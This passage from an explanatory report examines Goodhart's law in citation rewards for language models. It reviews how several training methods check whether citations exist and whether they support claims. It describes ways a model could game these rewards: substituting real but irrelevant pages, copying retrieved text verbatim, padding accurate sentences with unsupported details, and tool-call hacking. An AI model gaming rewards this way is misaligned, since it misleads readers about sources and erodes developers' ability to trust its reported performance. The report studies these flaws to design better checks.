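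According to another amendment, the study had run 12 of its 23 registered models. Naboulsi calculated that this gave it a 73 percent chance of detecting the predicted effect for obscure works, below its own minimum of 80 percent. The three extra models raised the chance to 83 percent. The effect still did not appear, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

### A measure that becomes a target

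*Goodhart's law* is the argument that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Students who attend more classes may get better grades, but if a school starts grading attendance, some will turn up and sleep. Attendance is then a worse measure of what students have learned.

The same could happen with citations. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 citations exist and 60 support their claims. A citation that passes the existence check has a 75 percent chance of supporting its claim (60/80). The developer then rewards the model for passing, and the model replaces the 20 invented citations with real pages on the right topic, two of which support their claims. All 100 citations now exist and 62 support their claims, but a citation that passes has only a 62 percent chance of supporting its claim. Since they all pass, the check no longer separates the citations that support their claims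 from those that don't.

A check can therefore lose value as a measure without making the answers worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward. In the example, support would have to fall below 60 to meet this definition. This could happen if the model replaced a good paywalled source, which the checker couldn't open, with a weaker page that loads.

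Confirming that the existence check suffers from Goodhart's law would take an experiment in which pressure to pass the check raises the share of cited works that exist, while the share that support the claims citing them stays flat or falls. Rao and colleagues showed the rise but did not measure support. Naboulsi did not measure support either. The judge in that study was told not to grade whether a work supported the surrounding claim, and the category for real but unsupportive citations stayed empty. The suspected target in that study was also the number of citations, not their existence.

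The closest evidence comes from Onweller and colleagues' test of search effort, in which links kept working while the sources' support for the claims fell sharply. But they did not reward the models for working links, so the test does not show that optimising for working links reduces support.

### Rewards for existence and support

Several training methods include some form of existence check in the reward, the score that training tries to increase. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, uses one of the simplest. Part of its reward is +1 if the citations in the text exactly match the identifiers in the review's own reference list, and −1 otherwise. This is referential integrity in the database sense, but the model writes both the citations and the list they are checked against, so a review that cites an invented paper and also lists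 it would earn the +1.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with a citation reward that gives a weight of 0.4 to whether cited identifiers exist and 0.6 to whether the cited passages support the claims. The agent can therefore gain up to 0.4 by replacing an invented identifier with that of an irrelevant passage, and up to 0.6 more by finding a passage that supports the claim.

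But models can also exploit a reward for citing sources that support their claims. For example, Shao and colleagues note that a model can copy retrieved text word for word, because a copied sentence always has a source that supports it, even if it doesn't answer the question. To discourage such tricks, they had another model compare answers during training and write new grading criteria. When they continued one training run with and without the citation reward, overall performance was about the same.

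*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights, for support and citation format. Its instructions allow the judge to rate a statement "fully supported" if the source supports most of its information. A model could learn to add an unsupported detail to an otherwise accurate sentence and still get the top rating.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem it calls *tool-call hacking*. An agent trained to use the right format and give the right answer may call a search tool and then ignore the results. In the paper's method, the agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite them by identifier. It earns a reward of +1 if the format is valid, the citations are consistent with the helpfulness statement, and every cited identifier is among the results. As published, the formula would also give +1 to an agent that marked every result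 unhelpful and cited nothing, much as a database accepts an empty foreign key.

Ma and colleagues therefore add rewards that are harder to earn by citing an arbitrary identifier. For one, they alter the cited evidence and test whether the agent changes its judgement of how useful that evidence is. Another is given for agreement between the final answer and the evidence.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) lets the model choose only from papers that its searches have returned. All of these papers exist, so the model can't get the reward just by citing a real paper. The reward is 1 if the model picks the paper that the original author cited and 0 otherwise. But authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims, and a different paper that supports the sentence equally well gets a reward of 0.

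All of these methods either combine the existence check with other rewards or guarantee existence by design, so their overall results can't show what a reward for existence alone would do. A direct test would train copies of one model, rewarding some for existence, some for support, some for both and some for neither. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the real goal separately from the reward. Here, that means having people, or a judge not used in training, measure support. They should count the supported claims as well as measure the share of citations that give support, because a model could raise that share by citing less.

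### Is a live but irrelevant link any better?

Removing invented links would have some value even if citations supported their claims no more often than before. Readers would not spend time looking for reports that don't exist. An invented reference can also end up in indexes and be cited in later work, and an attacker can register an invented package name. If a link leads to a real page, a reader can at least compare the page with the claim and find the mistake.

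On the other hand, a reader can discover a dead link with one click. If the model replaced it with a real page on the same subject, readers who click links without reading the pages would lose the only warning they would have noticed. Jeong raised this worry about working but wrong identifiers.

The check helps most clearly when the model deletes the link and tells the reader that it found no source. If the model substitutes another page, the developer can log the flagged link and check whether the new page supports the claim before anyone sees the answer. This second check matters more for replacements than for most citations, because the model wrote the claim before it found the page.
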